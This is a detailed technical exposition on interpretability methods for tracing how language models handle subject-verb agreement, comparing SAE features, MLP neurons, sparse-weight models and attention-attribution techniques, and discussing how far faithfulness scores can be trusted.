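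The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender accuracy" is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so about 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the classifier's accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
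| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers could not repeat the manual edit with neurons because they found essentially no neurons interpretable. Instead, they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons with the greatest effect on gender accuracy. The manual edit worked much better, even though it was made without that data.

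This is good evidence that the features were readable enough to be useful. Removing features by hand even worked better for the worst group than removing them with gender labels, perhaps because some features that help detect gender also help detect the profession. But the researchers knew that gender was the unwanted signal, which made the judgements easier than they would be in practice.

The comparison with neurons is weaker. Removing equal numbers of features and neurons isn't obviously fair, because a neuron circuit for agreement needs more than ten times as many units as a feature circuit. The "neurons" were again single coordinates rather than the neurons inside the MLP layers, so the result doesn't show how well editing those would work.

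### Neurons inside the MLP layer

Arora and colleagues looked at those inner neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers. Each of its MLP layers computes

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

output = W_down h

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is the nonlinear function. The vector h contains the activations of the layer's 14,336 neurons. The matrix W_down then mixes them into an output with 4,096 coordinates.

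This mixing makes single output coordinates a poor choice of unit. The vector a neuron adds to the output is normally nonzero in nearly every coordinate. If one neuron detects plural subjects, a circuit of neurons can include it as one node, while a circuit of output coordinates may need hundreds or thousands. The inner neurons are also special because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. If we rotated h before applying the function, the model would compute something else.

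For each of the four agreement templates, the researchers ranked the units on 300 contrastive pairs, kept the top *k*, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. When they ranked units with integrated gradients, circuits of inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

A different ranking method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons, out of about 459,000 MLP neurons at every token position in Llama 3.1 8B, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. Experiments on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters supported the same conclusion. Arora and colleagues also ranked units on single sentences rather than pairs, and the inner neurons again needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives.

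The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The tests ablate other MLP neurons but leave the attention layers running, so the heads that carry the subject's number to the verb still work but aren't counted. This doesn't affect the comparison with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, which also leave those heads uncounted. But we can't compare the 200 neurons directly with the feature circuits in Pythia-70M, whose nodes include attention and the residual stream.

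### How RelP ranks neurons

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the structure of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences of a pair and store the activations.
2. Work backwards from the metric on the clean sentence, treating part of each nonlinear step as a constant. The constants are the attention weights, the denominators used for normalisation, and the factor σ(g) in SiLU(g) = g · σ(g), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1.
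3. Wherever the model multiplies two activations, pass back only half of the usual gradient to each. This is the half rule.
4. Multiply the resulting coefficient for each neuron by the difference between its two activations.

The score is therefore

RelP(v) = ρ_v · (v_patch − v_clean)

where ρ_v is the coefficient from steps 2 and 3. The procedure needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

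SiLU, for example, has its lowest point near g = −1.28, where its value is −0.28 and its slope is zero. Suppose that g is −1.28 on the clean sentence and 1 on the other. The output then rises from −0.28 to 0.73, a change of 1.01. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by the difference in g and gets 0 × 2.28 = 0, so the neuron looks irrelevant. RelP replaces the slope with σ(−1.28), about 0.22, and gets 0.22 × 2.28 = 0.50, about half the true change.

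The gradient is the slope of the curve at the clean value, while RelP uses the slope of the line from the origin to that point. The line's slope is less sensitive to small bends in the curve. This probably explains much of the improvement in deep models, where a gradient passes through many such bends.

The half rule keeps the total of the scores correct, but it can underestimate the effect of a single change. If only one of two multiplied activations differs between the sentences, the true effect is the full gradient times the difference, and RelP gives half of that. Because RelP also fixes the attention weights, a neuron's score leaves out its effect on how strongly a head attends to the subject. These errors matter less here because Arora and colleagues used RelP only to rank neurons and then tested the circuits in the original, nonlinear model.

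*RelP*, the paper that gives the method its name, compares the scores with exact patching on indirect object identification. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching, which is too low to be useful. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

The same paper tests RelP on three of the agreement templates in Pythia-70M, using the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained. The resulting feature circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP did better than integrated gradients on neuron circuits, and on feature circuits without the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs.

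This experiment also helps separate Arora and colleagues' two changes. It used RelP but kept the old kind of neuron, and the circuits still needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's performance, while about 100 features explained most of it. RelP's better ranking evidently can't make up for a poor choice of unit. If what holds for Llama also holds for Pythia-70M, the large gap of 2024 came mainly from counting coordinates instead of the neurons inside the MLP.

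### What equal sparsity leaves open

The results for Llama refute the claim that neuron circuits for agreement must be much larger than feature circuits, but they don't show that people can understand the neurons. A neuron can be essential for choosing "are" and also respond to program code and dates, and faithfulness and completeness don't measure those other responses.

The crowdworkers' ratings don't settle the matter either, because they covered only the old kind of neuron. There is some direct evidence that inner neurons can be readable. For instance, the ten subject neurons in Yao and colleagues' 18-neuron circuit respond to plural nouns and hardly at all to other words.

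Arora and colleagues offer further evidence from a circuit they traced in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They interpreted the circuit using automatically written descriptions. From its 257 neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups that Anthropic's researchers had found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model.

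Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in the dataset. This shows that some important neurons have clear meanings. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the example is weak evidence about the other 234. They also excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand.

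A small set of neurons can still have too many connections to read. Arora and colleagues score the connection from neuron *s* to neuron *t* by multiplying the share of *t*'s value that comes from *s* by *t*'s own score. If *t* has a score of 0.6 and *s* supplies 30% of its value, the connection scores 0.18. They started from the top 1,000 neurons for agreement and removed the weakest connections. The best version of the method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read. They also say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

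Neurons have the advantage of leaving no error, since their contributions add up exactly to the MLP layer's output, while an SAE omits part of it. Neurons also avoid two known problems of dictionaries. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features, so "plural noun" might become separate features for plural people and plural animals. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive in some cases where it should apply because a more specific feature activates instead. A "plural noun" feature might be inactive on "children" because the dictionary has a feature for that word, so someone relying on the general feature's label would misjudge when it is active.

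Studying neurons also takes fewer computing resources. It doesn't require a dictionary, so researchers can compare many checkpoints of the same model, as Yao and colleagues did, without training new dictionaries for each one. Published dictionaries reduce this advantage for popular open models, but the SAEs still take up memory that a neuron circuit doesn't need.

Whether learned features are needed depends on the purpose. Inner neurons seem to work as well as features for finding a small set of units that controls agreement, and they take less compute. For a description that a person can read and check, SHIFT is still the best evidence in favor of features, but a fair comparison would give the same person a circuit of inner neurons to edit.

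### When important features are accidents of training

The case for features also depends on the dictionary's features being present in the model. If training a second dictionary on the same activations produced different features, a circuit built from either one would partly describe the dictionary rather than the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that separate training runs share about half their features, and that in seven of ten models the most important features recur even less often.

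Massive activations are extremely large values that a few dimensions take at a few tokens, often the first one in a text. They help create attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Because the values are so large, a single direction (the first principal component, or PC1) can account for nearly all the variation in a layer's activations. PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied.

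An SAE has to reconstruct this direction, but it can do so in many ways. Suppose an activation extends 10 units along PC1. One feature pointing that way, with an activation of 10, reproduces it exactly. So do two features that lie 60 degrees to either side of PC1, if each has an activation of 10:

10 · (0.5, 0.87) + 10 · (0.5, −0.87) = (10, 0)

The two features' components perpendicular to PC1 cancel. Ablating one feature halves the reconstruction's length along PC1 and adds a perpendicular error of 8.7 units. This makes the feature look very important, although neither feature's direction means anything by itself.

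TopK SAEs limit only the *number* of active features, so their training does little to favor the simple solution. Different training runs produce different combinations. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs per model from different random starting points and counted a feature as shared if another run contained a similar direction. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

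The share of total variance explained, the usual measure of SAE quality, can obscure how much the SAEs miss. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). Grammatical number is presumably represented outside PC1.

The researchers tried two fixes. One removes PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and adds it back afterwards. The other keeps the existing SAE but excludes features that partly align with PC1 from the ranking. They tested both on subject-verb agreement. For each ranking, they selected five of the top 50 features and set them to their values on a sentence whose subject has the opposite number. An edit succeeded if it reversed the model's choice between the two verb forms and if copying the values from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not reverse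 that choice.

| Model | Original ranking | PC1-aligned features excluded | SAE trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-2 | 0% | 34.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 17.4% | 9.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 15.6% | 17.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 29.8% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3% | 56.3% | 64.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 74.9% | 74.6% | 76.3% |
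| Gemma-2-2B | 77.1% | 77.1% | 75.1% |

The middle column is the most informative. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from zero to 67% without any change to the dictionary, so the SAE had learned useful agreement features all along and the ranking had missed them. In a similar experiment on that model, one feature worked practically as well as five, which fits the finding that a single direction carries most of the subject's number in pythia-1b. (Pythia-6.9B, where nothing worked, is a puzzle. It had only one training run, but so did three of the other models.)

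This probably doesn't undermine the published feature circuits for agreement very much. The researchers ranked features by how much removing them damaged next-word prediction in general. A contrastive pair measures a narrower effect, and a feature that rebuilds PC1 identically on both sentences scores zero. The penalty on activations in the Pythia-70M dictionaries of Marks and colleagues also favours the single feature over the pair, because the activations in the example above sum to 10 for the single feature and 20 for the pair. SAEs with this kind of penalty shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 features across runs.

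The risk is greater for circuits from single inputs, where nothing cancels, and for TopK dictionaries in strongly affected models. The problem also affects feature labels. In one test on Pythia-1.4B, a language model used written descriptions of features to predict where they would be active. It scored 0.55 on the 100 most important features and 0.77 on random features, where 0.5 is chance. Training without PC1 raised the score for the important features to 0.73, but it lowered the scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

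These SAEs are also small, and Delisle and Tan trained them on only 5 million tokens, compared with about 2 billion for the Pythia-70M dictionaries of Marks and colleagues. Larger published dictionaries vary, but in the Llama Scope dictionaries that Arora and colleagues used, the error outside PC1 was only slightly worse than the overall error, so hidden errors of this kind are unlikely to explain why neurons did so well against them. Neurons still have the advantage of not depending on a second round of training, so two people who study the same model will always be looking at the same neurons.

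### Training the model to be readable

Both approaches try to explain a model that wasn't designed to be understood. A third option is to train a model whose own parts are easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to very few others. This makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

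They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers. One is to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. This resembles agreement, because an earlier token has one of two properties and the model has to choose a later token to match. The model does it in three steps:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer computes two values. A "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark, and a "quote type" value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
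2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector to decide where to attend. The last token always sends out the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the quote type to the last position. A positive value promotes a double mark and a negative value promotes a single one.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is something like one neuron or one attention channel and an edge is one nonzero weight. It solves the task almost perfectly when every other node is fixed at its average activation. It explains what the head copies and, unlike a standard attribution graph, why the head attends to the right token.

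Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit for each task. They found that circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablating the circuits' nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Another circuit was used to predict the model's mistakes on new inputs, which is a harder test than ablation. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text to determine whether a list should close with one bracket or two. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete sparse model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that dense models may use a similar method, although they could also fail for other reasons.

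Even these models are not completely transparent. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9, and not all of the nodes have a single meaning across ordinary code. The researchers picked three tasks to study by hand because the tasks looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

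For a given model size, setting more of the weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

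They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side with "bridges", small networks that translate the activations of one into those of the other at every layer. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote mark. A second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. They call these results preliminary. They also note that each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so an explanation of the dense model would again depend on how well a learned dictionary reconstructs its activations.

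## What does an attribution graph leave out?

An attribution graph for subject-verb agreement in "The keys to the cabinet" can show that information about the subject's number moved from "keys" to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. It can't show why an attention head attended to "keys" rather than "cabinet". It also doesn't explain its error nodes, and it omits features that stayed inactive because something suppressed them.

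### Where a head looks and what it copies

To decide where to look, an attention head computes a score for the position *i* that will receive the information and each position *j* that it could copy from:

s_ij = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

Position *i* is called the query and position *j* the key (unrelated to the keys in the example sentence). A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. An attribution graph takes these weights as given, so it shows what the head copies but doesn't explain why the head attends to one position more than another.

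Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of this omission with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges to the output from features for "Sally" at the earlier "Sally" token. These edges don't explain why the model output "Sally" rather than another earlier word, such as "visiting" or "sad". The graph leaves out the step that would explain this, which is finding the word that had followed "Aunt" before.

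A multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War gave a similar result. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers say they found many cases where fixed attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

### Is agreement one of these cases?

When a phrase separates a subject from its verb, copying a grammatical number to the verb is easy because every noun has one, but copying it from the right noun is hard.

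An attribution graph that treats attention as fixed can omit an important part of the computation, even in a very small model. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on artificial agreement sentences. Each sentence had a subject and up to three other nouns of random number. Accuracy was over 99% regardless of how many other nouns there were. When the researchers blocked the second layer's attention from the verb position to the subject, accuracy fell to chance in three of four training runs. A graph with fixed attention would show the subject's number reaching the verb, but not how the model distinguished the subject from the other nouns.

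In larger models, the evidence on whether holding attention constant distorts the results depends on the question. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons of pythia-1b with attention held constant, then checked the ranking with integrated gradients, which don't need that simplification. The two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both. So holding attention constant probably does little harm when we only want to know which neurons carry grammatical number.

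This omission matters more when we ask how the model finds the subject, and the usual contrastive pairs, which differ only in the subject's number, don't help. "Keys" and "key" are both subjects, so a feature that marks the subject and attracts attention should be about equally active on both, and its effect cancels when we compare them. Finlayson and colleagues found that swapping the subject's number seemed to have little effect on attention heads in GPT-2, and they set heads to zero to get more consistent results.

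For the same reason, tests on individual attention connections are easy to misread. In pythia-1b, replacing what the main head takes from the subject has an effect of 0.380, while doing the same for the last noun has an effect of only 0.016. The smaller effect doesn't prove that the head ignores the last noun, because that noun is the same word in both sentences, so replacing its contribution would change little even if the head attended to it heavily.

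Some evidence from BERT, an older model that fills in a masked word using the text on both sides, suggests that choosing which position to attend to is an important part of agreement. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) measured the strongest gradient paths from the subject to a masked verb. In the last layer's attention, 76% of the subject's gradient ran through the keys, which help determine where the model attends. However, a gradient path is weaker evidence than an intervention, and BERT does a different task from the models discussed here.

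Attention weights don't necessarily show which heads help choose a verb's form either. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a definition from earlier work, in which a subject-verb head is one whose largest attention weight at a verb falls on the verb's subject unusually often. Four heads in GPT-2 small meet this definition. But these weights are measured after the model has read the verb, so these may not be the heads that help choose its form.

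### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Four months after "Circuit Tracing", Anthropic published a way to add the missing half. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. The attention score then splits into one term for every pair of features:

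s_ij = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ(i) · aₙ(j) · (vₘᵀ W_QK vₙ) + terms with constants and errors

Here aₘ(i) is the activation of feature *m* at the query position, aₙ(j) is the activation of feature *n* at the key position, and the v's are the features' directions. This split is exact, and the researchers call its terms QK attributions.

To apply this to "The keys to the cabinet", suppose that a "verb due next" feature is active at 2.0 on "cabinet" and a "subject noun" feature is active at 3.0 on "keys". If the product in brackets is 0.4, this pair adds 2.0 × 3.0 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the score for "keys". With a few more invented values:

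| Feature at "cabinet" (query) | Feature at the key position | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Verb due next | Subject noun, at "keys" | 2.4 |
| Verb due next | Plural subject, at "keys" | 0.2 |
| Verb due next | Noun after a preposition, at "cabinet" | −1.0 |

If the other three words have scores of 0, the softmax gives "keys" a weight of 0.80. Without the "subject noun" feature, the score for "keys" would be 0.2 and its weight about 0.29. The head would then copy only about a third as much of the plural signal, although the feature that encodes "plural" hasn't changed. A standard attribution graph would attribute none of this difference to the "subject noun" feature.

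We also need to know which heads are responsible for an edge. With transcoders, one edge can span many layers and include many chains of heads. In a model with 8 heads per layer, a signal can go through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, so five layers allow 9⁵ = 59,049 routes, even ignoring the choice of positions along the way.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then splits into a part for the MLP, a part that passes straight through, and one part for each head:

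aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀ W_O W_V vₛ) · A

where *s* is the source feature, *t* the target feature and A the head's attention weight between their positions. The researchers call these parts head loadings. They look for heads with large loadings, then examine the QK attributions of those heads.

Transcoders made the path through an MLP linear, but with residual-stream SAEs it is nonlinear again, so edges through the MLP may hold only for inputs close to the prompt under study. The researchers also tried methods that replace or decompose the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

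For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method found both missing steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to a title that comes before a name and copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles, and copy "Sally". The researchers then suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the chosen heads' attention computation. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

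This is good evidence because the intervention changed where the heads attended without directly changing what they could copy. But it required changing 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The researchers suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending, because the intervention required fewer than half as many heads when the researchers froze the attention of the rest.

Another example shows that attention heads can matter more than features. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features at "banana" contribute to both answers, but the differences between those features don't explain why the answers differ. Different heads carry the signal in each case, with some attending to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" only in the inputs to these heads' attention was enough to turn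 "Yes" into "No".

None of these case studies is about agreement, where one limitation of the method would matter. The method explains the attention score for each position separately, but attention depends on how the scores compare. To explain why a head attends to "keys" and not "cabinet", someone has to compare the terms that make up the two scores, and the researchers don't yet have an automatic way to find the important negative terms. There are also many terms to compare, since 100 active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for each head. Some models also encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so word order can affect the score without any feature representing it.

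### Tracing the causes of attention with ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take a different approach that needs no trained dictionary. Their method, ACC++, looks for "signals", parts of earlier components' outputs that cause a head to attend to a given position. It uses the singular value decomposition of the head's attention matrix:

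W_QK = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each pair of directions uₖ and vₖ is a channel. The score is high if the query position has a large component along uₖ and the key position has a large component along vₖ with a matching sign. To explain why a head at "cabinet" attends to "keys", one would:

1. Write the residual stream at each position as the sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers and the token embedding.
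2. Project each of these outputs onto each channel. Every combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate with integrated gradients how much each candidate adds to the attention weight.
4. Remove the candidates from the calculation, starting with the strongest, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

The method does this separately for the query and key positions. It starts with the components that affect the answer directly, explains their attention, and then does the same for any heads that supplied the signals. It uses activations from one forward pass, without a second prompt. Unlike QK attributions, it measures the attention weight after the softmax, so it accounts for the competition between "keys" and "cabinet".

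Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ mainly on indirect object identification. The average circuit in Gemma-2 2B had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for an earlier version of the method. A language model then wrote a description of each signal. The description fit the signal's strongest contexts reliably better than random contexts for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The smaller graphs are easier to survey, but most of their edges in the larger model still lack a reliable description.

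The circuits also differed between prompts. In GPT-2 small, they fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. The same head copied the correct name to the output in both groups, but it received different signals. When the correct name came second, several earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the copying head relied on vaguer cues about parallel structure. Pythia-160M's circuits varied more with surface wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then".

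When the researchers translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese, the multilingual model mGPT reused many of the same components, but the signals partly depended on the language. Circuits were more similar for closely related languages, although this result comes from only six language pairs.

If agreement works in a similar way, the same head may carry the number in different sentences but find the subject in several ways. The 18-neuron circuit in pythia-1b became much less effective when an adverb came before the verb. A change in the signals that direct attention could be one reason, but nobody seems to have tested this.

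ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal, so it would stop early if an MLP at "keys" marks the word as a subject. Its threshold is a rule of thumb, and its nodes are whole components instead of features. It would therefore complement an attribution graph rather than replace it.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also splits the space in which queries and keys interact into readable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that most attention connections disappear. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. But an explanation of the sparse model may not hold for the original.

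### When a trace ends at an error node

A transcoder misses part of an MLP's output. In the real model, that part depends on the MLP's whole input, but the local replacement model adds it as a constant. The graph shows this constant as an error node with no inputs, so a backward trace that reaches one must stop.

An unexplained error does little harm if other paths carry the same information, or if it affects only things like the probability of a verb, whether singular or plural. It hides the mechanism when no readable path carries the information. If layer 0 constructs the number signal in pythia-1b, as Yao and colleagues suspect, and a transcoder for that layer missed it, the graph would begin with an unexplained error at "keys". We could still see the number signal travel to the verb, but not how the model recognised a plural noun.

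An attribution graph is more likely to consist mostly of error nodes when the text is unusual, because the transcoder has seen little like it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware with scrambled spelling, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. Simple agreement sentences are much more ordinary, though a rare noun or an odd template could cause a milder version of the problem.

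This gap remains when attention is added to the graph. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to features for "correct answer", and that moving those features could change the model's choice. But when they tried to find out how the model identified 1945 as correct, error nodes again obscured the inputs from other words.

### Features that stay inactive

A graph contains only features that are active on its prompt, but a feature can matter by being inactive. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that cause "I can't answer" responses. Features for famous people suppress these features, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan wouldn't show by default that this suppression helped produce the answer.

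In "The keys to the cabinet", a "singular verb" feature could play the same role. Suppose it receives 1.2 from the "verb due next" feature and −2.0 from the plural-subject feature. Its pre-activation is −0.8, so it is inactive and all its outgoing edges are zero. Without the plural subject, it would be active at 1.2 and promote "is". Suppressing it is part of how the model predicts "are", but the graph shows only the features that promote "are" directly.

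We can recover the missing feature with a contrastive pair of sentences. On "The key to the cabinet", the "singular verb" feature is active and the plural-subject feature is inactive. If we include the features active on either sentence in both graphs, the graph for "keys" has an edge of −2.0 into the "singular verb" feature, which shows what suppressed it.

Pythia-1b's subject neurons represent "singular" mainly as the absence of "plural". A graph for "The key to the cabinet" built from such units would therefore show almost nothing at "key" that explains the choice of "is". We need to compare it with a graph for "The keys to the cabinet" to see that a plural signal is missing.

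The comparison doesn't always require matched pairs. Yao and colleagues found the same top 50 neurons whether they scored them by their activations on single sentences or by the difference between the two sentences in a pair. This is probably because their data contained both singular and plural subjects, so a neuron that was inactive on half of the sentences could still score highly on the other half. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it leaves out any neuron that is inactive on that prompt.

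However, we have to know which contrast to look for. Changing the subject's number reveals features for number, but not features that are suppressed in both sentences. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that become active when one other feature is removed. This might find these suppressed features without a second prompt.

### Features that are too narrow

Even the active features may divide the model's computation unhelpfully. Ameisen and colleagues found that feature splitting tended to get worse as their cross-layer transcoders got larger. If the graph for "The keys to the cabinet" has a feature for plural objects and the graph for "The guards near the doctor" has one for plural people, we can't tell from the features alone whether the model uses the same mechanism for both phrases.

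Feature absorption is harder to notice. If a specific feature for "children" activates in place of a general "plural noun" feature, the graph for a sentence about children shows a path from that word to "are", as if the model had memorised the verb form for this noun. The general feature may also be inactive in a sentence about a child, in which case comparing the two sentences wouldn't reveal it.

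Grouping features into supernodes helps with feature splitting, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it probably loses information. Suppose one feature responds to plural subjects and another to any plural noun. Both could go into a supernode called "plural", but only the first distinguishes "The keys to the cabinet" from "The key to the cabinets", so the group hides the distinction being tested. If suppressing the whole group made "are" less likely, that wouldn't show which feature was responsible.

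The labels can be wrong too. When the researchers studied addition, they could check features on every possible problem, and they found numerous mistakes in labels they had based on example texts. They had labeled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No one can check a grammar feature on every possible sentence, and a feature for "subject" can easily look like a feature for "noun near the start of a sentence".

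### The same gaps in sparse feature circuits

Sparse feature circuits don't hold attention constant, so their scores can include a feature's effect on where a head attends. In the example above, the score of a "subject noun" feature could include its effect in raising the weight on "keys" from 0.27 to 0.80. But the feature's activation hardly changes between the standard pairs, so the circuit leaves it out. One could instead compare its activation with zero, or use a pair in which a different noun is the subject, such as "The keys near the cabinet" and "Near the keys, the cabinet". Even then, the circuit would give only the total effect, without separating where the head attends from what it copies.

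Error nodes in a sparse feature circuit do have incoming edges. If number information passes from the embedding of "keys" through an error node to a plural feature, the circuit can show all three nodes. We still can't tell what the error node represents, but we can trace the path through it.

Inactive features are a problem only for circuits from single inputs, where the comparison is with zero and a feature that is already zero gets no score. With a contrastive pair, the "singular verb" feature gets a score because its activation differs between the two sentences.

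Feature splitting can harm a sparse feature circuit more than an attribution graph, because averaging over sentences pushes narrow features below the threshold. If ten features each detect plural subjects for a tenth of the nouns in the dataset, the circuit may omit all ten, even though each sentence depends on one of them. An attribution graph for a single sentence could still include the feature active in that sentence.

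## How far can the scores be trusted?

The 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues found for agreement across a relative clause has a faithfulness of 0.21. That score could change if the researchers ablated the rest of the model in another way, chose another metric or started the circuit at another layer. Even if the score stayed the same, it could be consistent with more than one mechanism.

### The choices behind one score

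Marks and colleagues had to settle at least seven details before they could calculate faithfulness. Most of them can hide something.

| Detail | Their choice | What the score then leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Mean activation over the dataset | Signals that are the same in every sentence |
| Averaging | Separate mean for each token position | How the model knows which word is the subject |
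| Metric | Preference for one verb form over the other | Whether the model still expects a verb at all |
| Ablated units | Nodes | Whether the edges in the diagram are right |
| Test sentences | Words not used to find the circuit | Features for particular words |
| First layer tested | Layer 2 | How the model first recognises a plural noun |
| Error nodes | Kept if they pass the threshold | How much of the score depends on unreadable nodes |

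Mean ablation keeps whatever the sentences have in common, such as the signal that a verb is due. Zero ablation removes that too. Substituting the value from the other sentence in the pair supplies the wrong grammatical number.

Swapped inputs are a stricter test than mean ablation when either of two paths can carry the subject's number and the circuit contains only one of them. With mean ablation, the circuit's faithfulness is 1. With swapped inputs, the two paths carry conflicting signals, which may cancel. The logit difference is then 0, halfway between 4 for the full model and −4 for an empty circuit, so faithfulness is 0.5.

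Averaging activations separately at each position preserves the sentence template. In "The secretaries near the cars", the second word is always the subject, so the average activation there still marks a subject noun but mixes singular and plural. A single average over all positions would mix nouns with "the" and "near", and the circuit would have to supply the missing structure. Separate averages make sense for isolating grammatical number, but with them the circuit doesn't have to locate the subject.

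The choice of metric can make a similar difference. Suppose the full model gives "are" a probability of 30% and "is" 1%, the circuit alone gives them 3% and 0.1%, and the empty circuit has no preference between them. The odds are 30 to 1 for both the full model and the circuit, so faithfulness is 1 if we use the logit difference. If we use the difference in probabilities instead, faithfulness is 0.029/0.29, or 0.1.

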